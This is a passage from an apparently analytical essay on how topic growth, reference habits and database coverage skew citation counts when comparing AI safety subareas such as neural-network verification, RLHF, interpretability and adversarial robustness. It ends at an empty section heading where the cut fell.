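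Some evidence fits this view. *The Right Job and the Job Right* (2019), a working paper that measured novelty by how unusual an article's keyword combinations were, found that high novelty raised citations by more than 40%. If novelty is part of quality, citations partly reflect quality. But new topics also produce unusual keyword combinations, so the measure may partly reflect growth. Sjögårde and Didegah cite earlier research on a single medical-physics journal, in which articles that reviewers had scored highly later received more citations. This is a reason to trust citations when comparing similar papers, but it gives little reason to trust them when comparing a verification paper with an RLHF paper.

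Those who hold the opposing view point out that most early papers on a topic didn't start it. These papers followed soon after the idea and were competent or mediocre. Sjögårde and Didegah argue that they still gain citations because later researchers need something to cite, and that the extra citations reflect early adoption rather than quality. An area can also boom for reasons that have little to do with its findings, such as an outbreak, new funding or a product that sells. After the h-index was introduced in 2005, articles about it multiplied and the topic's citations rose briefly, in what Rousseau and colleagues later called a bubble.

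Very early papers can receive far more citations than slightly later ones. In the network-theory data in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, the first 10% of papers averaged 101 citations each and the next 10% averaged 26. It would be surprising if quality had dropped by three quarters in so short a time. The sample is somewhat biased, because it consists of five famous early papers and the papers that cite them, so the first group was bound to include some exceptionally influential work. But a simple model that ignores the papers' content, and uses only their order of publication and the tendency to cite what others have cited, reproduces the averages well.

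Rapid growth is not a reliable sign of breakthroughs. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) measures how disruptive 41 million journal articles from 1965 to 2020 were. A paper scores high if later authors cite it without citing the work it built on. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same over that period, while total output grew sharply. Disruptive papers inspired research for a long time, whereas papers that were merely novel got short bursts of attention, so counting citations over only a few years would favour the novel ones. *Disruptive papers in science are losing impact* (2023) finds that in larger fields of physics, the more disruptive papers tend to have fewer citations than average. That finding concerns a field's size rather than its growth, but it suggests that large fields don't reliably reward the most original work.

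*Anatomy of Scientific Evolution* (Yun, Kim and Jeong, 2015) reaches a related conclusion from the use of scientific terms in English texts between 1800 and 2008. Its model implies that concepts that spread slowly but widely tend to have more "innate strength" than those that spread fast and widely. This is weaker evidence, because the strength is inferred from the model rather than judged by people who assessed the ideas.

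Most likely, each view is right about different papers. The few papers that caused their topic to grow largely earned their extra citations, while for the many that were on the same topic at the right time, the extra citations are largely luck. This second group will usually include the paper at the median, where Sjögårde and Didegah still found an effect. Their data can't be used to divide the total between the two groups, and they say the relation between growth-related citations and quality is unknown. In the funder's example from the beginning, the RLHF paper improved on an existing method, so it didn't found the topic. Unless later researchers adopted its improvement, a good part of its 900 citations is probably luck.

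Comparing a paper with others on the same topic from around the same date helps to tell the two groups apart. In the network-theory data, the most cited paper had 2,623 citations, 7.1 standard deviations above the average for its date. A 2006 paper with only 63 citations was 7.2 standard deviations above the average for its date. Good timing can't explain why either paper was cited so much more than others from around the same date.

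Another approach is to compare the growth in a paper's citations with the growth of its field. *Paper-Patent Citation Linkages as Early Signs for Predicting Delayed Recognized Knowledge* (2019) does this for a 1970 paper by the biologist John Maynard Smith on how proteins evolve, which other scientists largely overlooked until 1987. The eight fields the database assigns it to grew 0.7% to 8.1% a year after that, too slowly to account for much of the rise in its citations. But these fields are broad, such as "biology" and "genetics", and a narrow topic within them could have grown much faster.

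### The effect on researchers' choice of topic

If ordinary papers gain citations when their topic grows, researchers have a reason to choose topics they expect to grow. Someone who needs a strong citation record for a job application in four years might well do better with passable work on a topic that is about to grow quickly than with careful work on a slow one. *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication* half-jokingly advises scientists who want to be famous to write a modest paper in next year's hottest field. Sjögårde and Didegah warn that using citations in evaluation may draw researchers into hyped topics and make research less diverse. This movement would reinforce itself, because everyone who moves into a topic makes it grow, which raises the citation counts of those already there and makes the topic look still more attractive.

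This argument is plausible, but Sjögårde and Didegah don't test it. Evidence that growth raises citations doesn't establish that researchers change topic in response. Researchers also choose topics based on their interests, their supervisors and the available funding, and during the pandemic many had much better reasons than citations for turning to Covid-19. The incentive is also weaker for those who join at the peak of a boom, because they gain little from it. Many may join anyway because they see the high citation counts of people who arrived earlier.

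The harm done by rewarding researchers for following growing topics depends on why those topics grow. The reward sends people where they are useful if topics mostly grow because of real discoveries, but it draws them away from work that still needs doing if many grow because of hype or commercial demand. In AI safety, a researcher who could make proofs about neural networks require less computation might instead write one of next year's many RLHF papers, and citation counts alone would make that look like a good decision.

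## Measuring how fast verification, robustness and other safety research have grown

Growth puts a verification paper at a disadvantage only if, after it came out, its area grew more slowly than the area of the paper it is competing with. Robustness research has grown fairly slowly since recent robustness papers came out, but it grew quickly after the older ones. It is plausible that verification has grown slowly too, but nobody seems to have published the yearly counts needed to check.

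### Calculating a growth ratio

To compare growth in verification and RLHF, the funder with two papers from spring 2022, one from each area, first needs a written rule for which papers belong to each. The rule must be strict enough that two people would sort the same papers the same way. For example, a paper might count as verification if its abstract claims a proof about a neural network's behaviour for every input in some set.

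The funder next chooses a corpus, a fixed collection of publications such as everything on arXiv or all the papers that certain conferences accepted. It should include the places where likely citers publish. The funder then counts the matching papers in each calendar year and calculates growth ratios as Sjögårde and Didegah did.

With two-year periods instead of the three-year ones, the ratio for a 2022 paper is the output of 2023 and 2024 divided by the output of 2021 and 2022. The yearly RLHF counts in *A genealogy of AI safety* are 25, 43, 275, 1,010 and 1,777 for 2021 to 2025, so the ratio is 1,285 / 68, or 18.9. This is of little use until the funder has a ratio for verification too, because only the difference between the areas can distort the comparison.

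Finally, the funder should repeat the count with a second rule or a second corpus. If the two ratios differ widely, the result depends heavily on the definition used, and any correction based on one of them would be unreliable.

Some corpora are poorly suited to measuring growth, such as the citation-based database described in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a LessWrong post. Its creator asked the language model Claude to find safety papers, which produced about 350, then collected the roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of those and kept about 3,000 that Claude confidently classed as safety research. According to the post, this method favours work close to the starting papers and probably misses some papers from 2020 and 2021. An area whose researchers rarely cite the starting papers would look small even if it produced many papers, and the missing early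 papers would make growth look faster than it was. The database may be good for finding papers, but a growth ratio taken from it would depend on the same citations that the funder wants to correct.

### RLHF, interpretability and safety as a whole

The widest recent count comes from *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 LessWrong post. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model read each title and abstract and classed 2,328 of the papers as AI safety. The count rose from 9 in 2019 to 48 in 2022, 370 in 2024 and 999 in 2026, even though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. The conferences also grew, from 2,701 accepted papers in 2019 to 12,249 in 2025.

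*A genealogy of AI safety* searched arXiv by keyword instead. It found 69 interpretability papers in 2021, 81 in 2022, 125 in 2023, 257 in 2024 and 657 in 2025. A combined search for safety research, which counts each paper once, found 351, 427, 890, 2,191 and 3,813 papers in the same years. The table gives the two-year growth ratios calculated from these counts.

| Papers counted | Ratio for a 2022 paper | Ratio for a 2023 paper |
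|---|---|---|
| RLHF, arXiv search | 18.9 | 8.8 |
| Interpretability, arXiv search | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| All AI safety, arXiv search | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| All AI safety, three conferences | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| All accepted papers, three conferences | 1.6 | 1.8 |

RLHF is the outlier, with a 2022 ratio more than seven times that of interpretability, which many people think of as a booming area. An interpretability researcher whose 2022 paper was compared with an RLHF paper from the same year would have had much the same complaint as the verification researcher. A year later the gap had narrowed to a factor of two, because much of RLHF's growth had already happened and interpretability's growth was speeding up.

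The two rows for safety as a whole show how much the definition matters. They cover the same field and years, but the conference figures are 50% higher for 2022 and more than 50% higher for 2023.

Keyword searches also tend to exaggerate the growth of areas with new names. *A genealogy of AI safety* warns that a term such as "RLHF" appears on arXiv later than the work it describes. Its RLHF search also includes direct preference optimisation, a training method introduced only in 2023. The search misses some earlier papers on the same problem because they used other words, so the early counts are too low and the ratios too high. Broad terms, by contrast, match too many papers. Dropping the bare word "interpretability" from that area's search cut the count severalfold, because the word had matched a lot of ordinary machine-learning research.

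### Robustness at the three conferences

Interpretability is the largest safety area in the conference data, with 657 papers over all years (coincidentally the same number the arXiv search found for 2025 alone). Alignment training, the category closest to RLHF, has 457 and adversarial robustness has 298. The post gives only these totals, and the yearly counts by area needed for exact ratios are on its website and in its data files. But it does report that adversarial robustness was the largest area in 2020–2022 and that interpretability passed it in 2023, which is enough to put limits on their growth.

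There were 105 safety papers in 2020–2022. Fewer of them were on interpretability than on adversarial robustness, so at most 52 were on interpretability. Even if all nine safety papers from 2019 were also on interpretability, there were no more than 61 interpretability papers by the end of 2022. At least 596 must have come in the following four years, almost ten times as many.

The limits for adversarial robustness are looser. Only 114 safety papers existed by the end of 2022, so at least 184 of the 298 adversarial robustness papers came later, a ratio of later to earlier papers of at least 1.6. The true ratio must be higher, because some of the 114 early papers were certainly about other areas. If 40 of them were about adversarial robustness, for example, the ratio would be about 6.5. Safety research as a whole grew by a factor of 19.4 between the same two periods. Adversarial robustness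 grew by less than that if it had 15 or more of the first 114 papers, which is very likely because it led the field in three of those four years. So it probably grew more slowly than the rest of safety research, but still several times over.

This is weak evidence because the conference counts include so little robustness research. The classifier found only 26 safety papers of any kind at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2020, when arXiv already held more than a thousand papers on adversarial examples. Its safety class covers "frontier & misalignment" research, and papers on reliability belong to a separate class. The classifier probably put much of the work on fooling or protecting image classifiers in the reliability class or under general capabilities. Some of the measured growth may therefore come from robustness researchers describing their work in the language of AI safety more often than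 they used to.

The result also depends on what counts as robustness. The classification has separate categories for red-teaming, in which people search for prompts that make a model misbehave (286 papers), and for safeguards (199). Someone who regards such prompts as hostile inputs could reasonably add both categories to adversarial robustness, which would bring it to 783 papers, more than interpretability. The citation-based database seems to use a different definition, since one reader suggested splitting its adversarial robustness category into several kinds of jailbreak (prompts that get around a model's safety training).

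None of the 17 categories covers verification, so nobody can calculate its growth ratio from the published totals. A paper that proves a classifier robust might be counted under adversarial robustness or might not be counted as a safety paper at all. Because the code and classification prompts are public, someone could fairly easily add a verification category and classify the same 55,794 papers again, though this would still miss the formal-methods conferences.

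### The boom in adversarial examples

Older figures give a very different picture of robustness. In the CSET brief *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) looked for safety research among clusters of papers that an algorithm had grouped by their citations. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained one of their keywords and at least half were about AI. After reading titles and abstracts, they kept eight clusters, with 15,197 papers in total.

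Three of the eight clusters were on robustness. The largest had 4,406 papers, almost all about adversarial examples. Another had 967 papers on a mixture of attacks, and the third had 781 on testing and verifying machine-learning systems. The robustness clusters contained almost no papers before 2014, grew slowly from about 2015 and began growing rapidly around 2017. Interpretability also grew rapidly in the second half of the decade. Reward learning grew less sharply, because papers on it were already appearing steadily in the early 2010s.

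Within a few years the order had reversed. An evaluator who used these figures in 2021 to give slower areas extra credit would have given it to reward learning, including RLHF papers that were about to benefit from the fastest growth in the field. An area's past growth was still a poor predictor of its future growth, although the comparison isn't exact, because much of the reward learning in the CSET clusters was about robots copying human demonstrations and RLHF is now mostly about language models.

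The early papers on adversarial examples were well placed to collect citations. One of the first, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, came out in 2015, just before the boom, and had more than 6,000 citations when Toner and Acharya wrote. It surely earned many of them by helping to start the area. But a routine 2016 paper on the same subject would also have had a rapidly growing number of later papers that might cite it.

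We can piece together later growth from lists of papers. Carlini (2018), a security researcher, linked to a list of adversarial-example papers that had more than 1,000 entries by November 2019. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reported over 3,000 arXiv papers on attacks and defences since the first survey of the subject. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, Carlini's list had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025. Waseda University now continues the list automatically, using a classifier trained on it, and had added 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026.

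These totals imply roughly 1,100 new papers a year between late 2019 and mid-2021, an average of about 2,600 a year over the next four years, and about 2,900 in the most recent year. Output therefore more than doubled after mid-2021, but then seems to have levelled off. If it had kept rising in a straight line, it would have reached nearly 3,900 a year by 2026.

The estimate is rough because the first two totals are rounded and the 2021 survey may have counted by different rules. The classifier was also trained on older papers, so it could miss new ones that describe attacks on language models in unfamiliar terms, which might explain some of the levelling off. If the figures are about right, adversarial examples are now a large area that is growing slowly. The area produces more papers a year than RLHF did in 2025, but size alone doesn't raise the average citation count.

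### The missing count for verification

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, tried to measure growth in eleven areas up to 2019. They refined their searches until about 90% of sampled results belonged to the intended area. They dropped verifiability because they couldn't find a search that produced accurate enough results. Interpretability contributed most to the field's growth, and adversarial robustness grew strongly too.

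The growth of verification research is hard to measure partly because "verification" has several meanings. Engineers verify chips and computer programs, and "face verification" means checking whether two photographs show the same person, often with a neural network. A search for "verification" and "neural network" will find papers on all of these.

*Application of AI to formal methods* (2024) counted papers that use AI to assist formal methods. It found 32 in 2019, 48 in 2020, 39 in 2021 and 51 in 2022, so the output of 2021–2022 was only 1.1 times that of 2019–2020. This is not good evidence that verification grows slowly, because verification researchers do the reverse and use formal methods to check AI. The study's count of 21 papers for 2023 is incomplete because the search took place before the year was over.

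Literature reviews are no better as a substitute. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019) selected 83 studies, while *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) selected 18. The numbers differ because the reviews cover different parts of the area and have different rules for inclusion, not because the area shrank. More than half of the 18 papers were from 2022 or early 2023, which hints at recent growth, but the review aimed to cover a variety of approaches, not every paper.

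An annual competition for neural-network verification tools, held since 2020, gives some evidence of the community's size. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that 11 teams took part in 2026, and they list 13 tools. They also say the competition is becoming more expensive to run as more tool authors enter more benchmarks, so the community doesn't seem stagnant. However, many verification researchers never enter, and the number of teams is a poor guide to the number of papers.

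Toner and Acharya's cluster of 781 papers is the closest to a published total, but it mixes verification with testing and some work on adversarial examples. They plotted growth for robustness as a whole, not for each cluster. None of their ten robustness keywords refers to verification or proof, so they could have missed a cluster of formal-methods papers that seldom mentioned adversarial examples.

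Existing data may allow a usable count for part of the area. *A Literature Review on Verification and Abstraction of Neural Networks* (Kanav, Křetínský and Rieder, 2025) covers research from the formal-methods community. Its data, published as *Reproduction Package for Submission* (2024), include the papers from every conference considered, the subset that contained the review's keywords, and the decisions about which to keep. An analyst could sort the final selection by year and extend it to 2026. Adding a verification category for the three machine-learning conferences would cover both of the communities that do most of the research.

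Until somebody does this, the comparison with RLHF is still fairly safe. If there were 100 verification papers in 2021–2022, there would have to be almost 1,900 in 2023–2024 to match RLHF's ratio for 2022, and there is no sign of growth on that scale in the competition or the reviews. Matching interpretability would take only about 250, which is quite possible.

### Citations of safety research as a whole

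The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project, has published growth and citation figures for AI safety research as a whole. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that output grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022. The average safety article had 33 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. The update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, estimates growth of 312% between 2018 and 2023, with an average of 28 citations for safety articles and 16 for AI articles.

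A growth advantage would produce this pattern. The age of the articles is also unlikely to explain the difference in citations, because a fast-growing field has a high proportion of recent articles, which should lower its average. ETO's update added many articles from 2023, which may partly explain the fall from 33 to 28.

But AI research was growing too, and safety's citation advantage depends on the difference between the two growth rates. ETO's figure implies that safety research grew by about 33% a year, while accepted papers at the three machine-learning conferences grew by about 23% a year between 2019 and 2022. If papers in each group cited only papers from the same group published in the previous five years, as in the earlier model, the average safety paper would collect 1.2 to 1.3 times as many citations in five years as the average AI paper. ETO found about twice as many. Three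 conferences are a crude stand-in for all AI research, but this rough comparison suggests that faster growth explains only part of the gap.

Several things could explain the citation average. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produce the most safety articles, and work from well-known institutions tends to attract attention. ETO's very broad definition of safety also includes subjects such as algorithmic fairness and explainable machine learning, which researchers in medicine or law may cite. ETO warns that the model it uses to find safety articles makes mistakes. Safety papers could also be better on average. A single average for the whole field can't separate these explanations. That would require growth ratios and citation counts for each area, comparing papers of the same age.

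In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) use 106,622 conference papers from 2000 to 2024 to compare five categories: artificial intelligence, computer vision, machine learning, natural language processing, and web and information retrieval. None corresponds to a safety area. Papers on adversarial examples could be in computer vision or machine learning, and RLHF papers in machine learning or natural language processing. Computer vision had the greatest academic impact of the five, which may have helped papers about attacks on image classifiers, but this can't be checked from the study.

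### Papers for which slow growth is a fair assumption

The assumption of slow growth is wrong for adversarial-example papers from about 2014 to 2018. They came out before or during one of the fastest expansions in AI safety, so an evaluator who raised their citation counts to make up for slow growth would be rewarding them twice.

After the period around 2021 and 2022, output on adversarial examples more than doubled, which is close to interpretability's ratio of 2.5 for 2022 but far below RLHF's. From 2023, the gap in growth with interpretability is probably real too. To match interpretability's ratio of 4.4, research on adversarial examples would have had to produce more than 4,000 papers a year in 2024 and 2025 and then drop suddenly to 2,900. The same conclusion doesn't apply to robustness research on language models, because attacks on chatbots and defences against them became large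 subjects only recently.

A verification paper from 2022 or 2023 has very probably had fewer new papers that could cite it, relative to the size of its area, than an RLHF paper from the same year. It is unknown whether it has also been at a disadvantage compared with papers on interpretability or adversarial examples.

Most of the growth that will affect citation counts for papers from 2025 and 2026 hasn't happened yet. A funder's guess about which areas will expand can be wrong. In 2021, a guess based on recent growth would have favoured adversarial examples over RLHF.

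## Publishing habits and databases that also change the counts

Verification, robustness and alignment researchers publish in different places and cite differently, and databases miss more of some communities' work than of others'. Any of these differences could give two papers very different citation counts even if their areas had grown equally fast. So even with an exact growth ratio for verification, the funder couldn't work out how much of a citation gap came from growth.

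### Four research communities

Formal-methods researchers publish at conferences such as Computer Aided Verification (CAV) and Tools and Algorithms for the Construction and Analysis of Systems (TACAS). Their methods also apply to programs, chips and communication protocols, so many people at these conferences have little reason to cite a paper about neural networks. Scinapse's *information about Formal verification field*, a page on an academic search engine, counts 15,600 papers on formal verification. An algorithm sorted the papers, so the count is rough, and probably only a small share of them are about neural networks.

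Most robustness researchers belong to the much larger machine-learning and security communities. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) lists 4,036 papers at NeurIPS and 2,261 at ICLR for 2024. Almost anyone who trains a model could have a reason to cite a paper on how models fail. Some robustness work also appears at security conferences and at a specialist conference, Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, which had published only about 130 papers by 2025.

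Engineers who certify safety-critical systems, such as flight controllers, have to convince a regulator or customer that the system is safe to use. Some of them publish in engineering journals and at safety conferences, but much of their writing is standards, internal reports and safety arguments that never become research papers. These engineers can use a verification method heavily without adding to its citation count. There is no good figure for the size of this community.

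Alignment researchers at companies and non-profits publish at machine-learning conferences and on arXiv, but also post reports on their own websites and essays on forums such as LessWrong. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) found 2,874 papers purely on AI safety at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 9,634 authors who wrote only on safety, 1,233 had at least two papers in the collection. These figures include robustness research and exclude reports and forum posts, so they are only a rough guide to how many alignment researchers there are.

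### Measured differences between computing subfields

Formal methods rarely has its own category in citation studies. An exception is an undated summary of preliminary results by Druszcz and Vignatti, *Citation Disparity in Sub-Areas of Brazilian Computer Science*. They collected 46,000 publications by 1,100 Brazilian researchers and could match 11,000 of them to a subfield. Papers with 20 or more citations were three times as common in security and cryptography as in formal methods and logic. However, the comparison counts all citations since publication, which favors subfields with older papers. It also covers only Brazilian researchers, few of whom are likely to work on AI safety.

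An older study, *How Productivity and Impact Differ Across Computer Science Subareas* (2013), found no such gap between neighbouring subfields. It randomly sampled 100 papers from 2006 in each of 17 areas and counted their Google Scholar citations as of November 2011. Management information systems had the highest median citation rate, and computer architecture and multimedia had the lowest. Machine learning, security, theory and programming languages fell in the middle, with no significant differences between them. Formal methods was not one of the areas, but much of it lies between theory and programming languages.

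This suggests that any general citation advantage that machine learning has over such areas is fairly recent, since the 2006 papers had collected their citations before deep learning became popular. But samples of 100 papers could easily miss a moderate difference.

The ranking of subfields by citations can also change. *Citation analysis of computer systems papers* (Frachtenberg, 2023) followed 2,088 papers from 50 conferences held in 2017. After five years, security, databases and computer architecture were among the subfields with the highest median citations. Architecture had been near the bottom in the 2006 sample. The two studies selected papers differently, so the change may not be real, but evaluators should not assume that an old ranking still holds.

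Britain's national research assessment took such differences into account in 2014. According to REF's *Contextual citation data*, panels that used citations received worldwide citation averages for each subject category and publication year. Dix used these data in *Citations and Sub-Area Bias in the UK Research Assessment Process* to compare computing papers with others in their own sub-area.

### Community size

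The 2006 sample is consistent with the earlier point that a larger community doesn't by itself give the average paper more citations. *How Productivity and Impact Differ Across Computer Science Subareas* found no significant correlation between an area's median citation rate and its number of researchers (−0.26) or papers (−0.25). With only 17 areas, the study could have missed a weak relationship. Frachtenberg did find a positive correlation of 0.57 between the number of papers on a topic and how well cited they were, but warned that his choice of conferences might have affected it.

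Venue size matters more for very highly cited papers and for venue rankings. In Frachtenberg's data, papers with over 500 citations came from conferences that had accepted 86 papers on average, compared with 59 for the rest. Google Scholar ranks venues by their h5-index, the h-index of the papers they published in the last five years. Vrettas and Sanderson found in *Conferences vs. journals in computer science* that biases make this measure difficult to use.

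A conference can have a higher h5-index simply because it publishes more papers. Suppose a tenth of the papers at each of two conferences get at least 50 citations. A conference with 50 papers a year will have 25 such papers after five years, so its h5-index must be below 50. One with 2,000 papers a year will have 1,000, so its h5-index will be at least 50 and probably much higher. An evaluator who sees a higher h5-index for NeurIPS than for CAV can check whether size explains the difference by comparing the median citations of papers from the same year.

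### Reference lists

Areas also differ in the length of their reference lists. In the steady area described earlier, 12 recent references per paper gave the average paper 4 citations a year. Waltman and colleagues compare it with an equally steady field whose papers have only 3 recent references each and receive an average of 1 citation a year.

Machine-learning papers now have long reference lists. The average NeurIPS paper had about 11 references in 1987 and about 61 in 2022, and the average fell slightly over the next two years, according to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026). The average rose faster at CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction, from 28.8 references in 2015 to 88.6 in 2024, according to *Past, Present, and Future of Citation Practices in HCI* (2024).

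There seems to be no similar series for CAV or TACAS, but an evaluator could make a rough comparison in an afternoon by taking 20 recent papers from each area and counting the references to work from the previous five years. If RLHF papers average 40 such references and verification papers average 20, reference habits alone could double the RLHF counts. This effect depends on the reference lists of the citing papers, not the list in the paper under evaluation. A verification paper therefore also benefits from the long lists in machine-learning papers that cite it, which is why source normalisation weights each citation by the list it comes from.

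### The age of cited work

A short citation window favours areas whose authors cite recent work. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (2024) measured the age of the references in about 300,000 arXiv papers. The table gives the averages for four of its categories.

| arXiv category | Mean age of references in 2013 (years) | Mean age in 2022 (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 10.9 | 7.6 |
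| Artificial intelligence | 17.6 | 7.2 |
| Cryptography and security | 9.7 | 7.6 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 13.0 | 14.2 |

The study has no category for logic or formal methods. Algorithms is the closest of its four categories in style, since algorithms papers also consist largely of proofs. *Sic Transit Gloria Manuscriptum* (2015) likewise found that among computing fields, algorithms and theory had the smallest decline in the share of citations going to older papers. Verification researchers may plausibly also cite older work than machine-learning researchers do, but these figures don't establish it.

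Suppose a verification paper and an RLHF paper will each collect 100 citations in the long run, but after five years the first has 30 and the second has 60. At that point, the RLHF paper looks twice as influential. An evaluator can look for this by checking each paper's citations year by year. If the verification paper's yearly count is still rising while the RLHF paper's has started to fall, the five-year totals understate the verification paper's eventual share of the citations.

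Posting a preprint also raises early citation counts. In Frachtenberg's sample, papers cited within six months had free copies online after 3.8 months on average, compared with 5.5 months for all papers. But more than half of the citations to the papers cited early were self-citations, so free copies are only part of the explanation.

Citation age depends partly on a field's growth, because a growing field has more recent papers to cite. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* found that the AI categories had both the fastest growth and the steepest fall in reference age. An evaluator who corrects separately for growth and citation age may therefore correct for the same thing twice.

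The fall is also evidence against the growth model's fixed-shares assumption, at least for AI. AI researchers have shifted their citations towards newer work instead of keeping each past year's share constant, so the model's lower estimates of the growth advantage are probably more accurate for these fields.

### Conferences and preprints in databases

A paper missing from a database has no citation count there, and the works it cites each lose a citation. A database that leaves out an area's main conference can therefore lower the counts of the papers it does include.

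*Invisible Work in Standard Bibliometric Evaluation of Computer Science* (Wainer, Goldenstein and Billa, 2011) compared computer scientists' own publication lists with Web of Science. On average, the database lacked 66% of a researcher's work, and the missing share was relatively high for AI researchers. Coverage has probably changed a good deal since then. Waltman later reported that Web of Science still had gaps for important conferences, and that hardly anyone had compared conference coverage across the main databases.

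Scopus had better coverage of the conferences that Frachtenberg studied, missing 123 of the 2,088 papers, or about 6%. For the rest, its citation counts were generally lower than Google Scholar's, but the two sets of counts had a correlation of 0.99. The choice of database therefore made little difference to comparisons within systems research. It could still affect comparisons between formal methods and alignment, because alignment papers are more likely to get their citations from preprints and company reports.

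Google Scholar counts citations from preprints, theses and technical reports, but Google publishes no list of its sources. OpenAlex, a free database, is also very broad. *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses* (2024) could match only 37% of OpenAlex's works to a source in Scopus. But *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) found that OpenAlex had just 2.4% fewer computer-science papers than Scopus among those institutions' publications in leading journals. Coverage of leading journals is therefore similar, and most of the difference is in other sources, including the conferences and preprints where most safety research appears.

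An evaluator can check how much database coverage affects a paper's citation count by searching Scopus for the 20 most recent works that cite it in Google Scholar. If Scopus lacks 15 of the 20 for an RLHF paper but only 5 of the 20 for a verification paper, the RLHF paper's count depends much more on Google Scholar's broader coverage.

### Duplicate records and forum posts

Many papers appear first on arXiv and later at a conference, and a database may treat the two versions as separate works. This splits the citations between two records, so an evaluator who finds only the conference version gets too low a count. Duplicate records of a citing paper can inflate the count, because the same reference can count twice. Waltman discusses a similar problem with conference papers that reappear in journals, which increases the number of publications and probably lowers the average number of citations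 for each.

A search for the title and first author usually finds both the preprint and the conference paper. Suppose the preprint has 40 citations and the conference paper has 25. The correct total is 65 only if no citing work appears in both lists. If ten works appear in both, the total is 55. The problem probably affects robustness and alignment more than certification work, because more papers in those two areas start as preprints.

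Forum posts mainly lower the citation counts of alignment researchers. A post that discusses a paper at length may not count as a citation in any database, and a post that introduces an important idea may have no database record to which citations can be attached. Formal papers do cite such posts. Roytburg and Miller's study, for example, cites one from the Alignment Forum. The evaluator can search the forums for a paper's title and count the posts that use its results, leaving out those that only include it in a list of links. These posts belong in a total separate from the citation count, because nobody has a comparable count for papers that only formal-methods researchers discuss.

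### Citations that flow one way

Applied work often cites basic work without being cited in return. An engineer who certifies a braking system may cite the verification method used in the proof, while later papers on the method have little reason to cite the certification work. This raises the counts of verification papers relative to certification papers. Robustness papers may gain citations relative to verification papers in a similar way, because a paper that proves a network safe from adversarial examples will usually cite research on adversarial examples, while researchers who design attacks often don't need to cite the proofs.

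An evaluator can measure the flow of citations between verification and adversarial-example research by checking the references in 30 papers from each area. Suppose the verification papers contain 90 references to adversarial-example research, and the adversarial-example papers contain 10 references to verification. The total flow also depends on the number of papers in each area. If nine times as many papers on adversarial examples appear each year, the total is about the same in both directions. Verification gives more citations than it receives only if that ratio is below nine.

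Research that combines two areas may also have more trouble getting noticed in AI than elsewhere. Mahajan (2025), in *Collaboration and citations in computer science*, analysed 138,141 papers from 2000 to 2020 and compared papers by authors from several areas with other papers that had the same number of authors. In systems research, papers whose authors came from three or more areas had about 25 to 40 more citations than expected, but in AI there was almost no benefit. He passes on a suggestion that papers outside the mainstream have trouble standing out because the field moves so fast.

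That could be a problem for neural-network verification, which often needs people from both formal methods and machine learning. However, the source is an unreviewed blog post, and Mahajan had an AI agent write the code, which he tried not to read. He also didn't report results for verification.

### Separate research communities

People often learn about papers from their co-authors, so communities that rarely work together may also rarely cite each other. The best data on such a divide involving AI safety come from Roytburg and Miller's study of AI safety and AI ethics researchers. They started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve machine-learning, language-processing and specialist conferences. They selected papers using safety and ethics keywords, then had a language model check the matches, which left 6,442 papers. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords,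 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Of these links, 83.1% were between researchers in the same group. Connections between the groups were also less common than chance would suggest. Within five co-author steps, 16.9% of the pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller randomly reassigned the labels.

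The 5% of authors with the most connections lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the groups. The study presents this as evidence that a few people hold the groups together. With random labels the figure was 86.4%, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network and would exist without any divide between the groups. The abstract attributes the connections to 5% of papers, but the results are about authors. By the study's own classification, about half of the 4,564 authors in the network had published on both subjects, so the communities overlap more than the 83.1% figure suggests.

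The study measures co-authorship, not citations, and Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that people may read and cite work by researchers they never collaborate with. None of the twelve conferences specialises in formal methods, and the study gives no separate result for verification researchers. Still, it makes a similar divide between formal methods and machine learning plausible. If that divide exists, few of the new authors in machine learning will come across verification papers, so the field's growth won't bring those papers many extra citations.

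An evaluator can see which fields cite a paper by sorting its citing works by venue. If a verification paper has 60 citations and 55 come from formal-methods conferences, machine-learning researchers have hardly cited it. They might not know about it, or they might know about it and not find it useful, and the count doesn't show which.

### Looking up a paper in two databases

Looking up both papers in Google Scholar and Scopus on the same day is a quick way to check how much the database affects the comparison. Suppose the funder's verification paper has 60 citations in Google Scholar and 30 in Scopus, while the RLHF paper has 900 and 300. The RLHF paper then leads by 15 to 1 in Google Scholar and 10 to 1 in Scopus. The choice of database changes the ratio by a factor of 1.5, so most of the gap must have other causes.

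Google Scholar normally shows a higher count than Scopus. The gap needs an explanation when it is proportionally much larger for one paper than for the other, and the evaluator can usually find one in the list of citing works. If most of the extra citations come from preprints and reports, the databases differ in coverage. If the same titles appear twice, Google Scholar has counted duplicates. If Scopus has no record of the paper, the evaluator should treat the Scopus count as missing, not as zero.

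When the ratios are similar, coverage is probably not the main reason the papers' citation counts differ. The difference could still come from growth, longer reference lists, the quality of the work, or forum posts that neither database counts.

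## Correcting citation counts for growth

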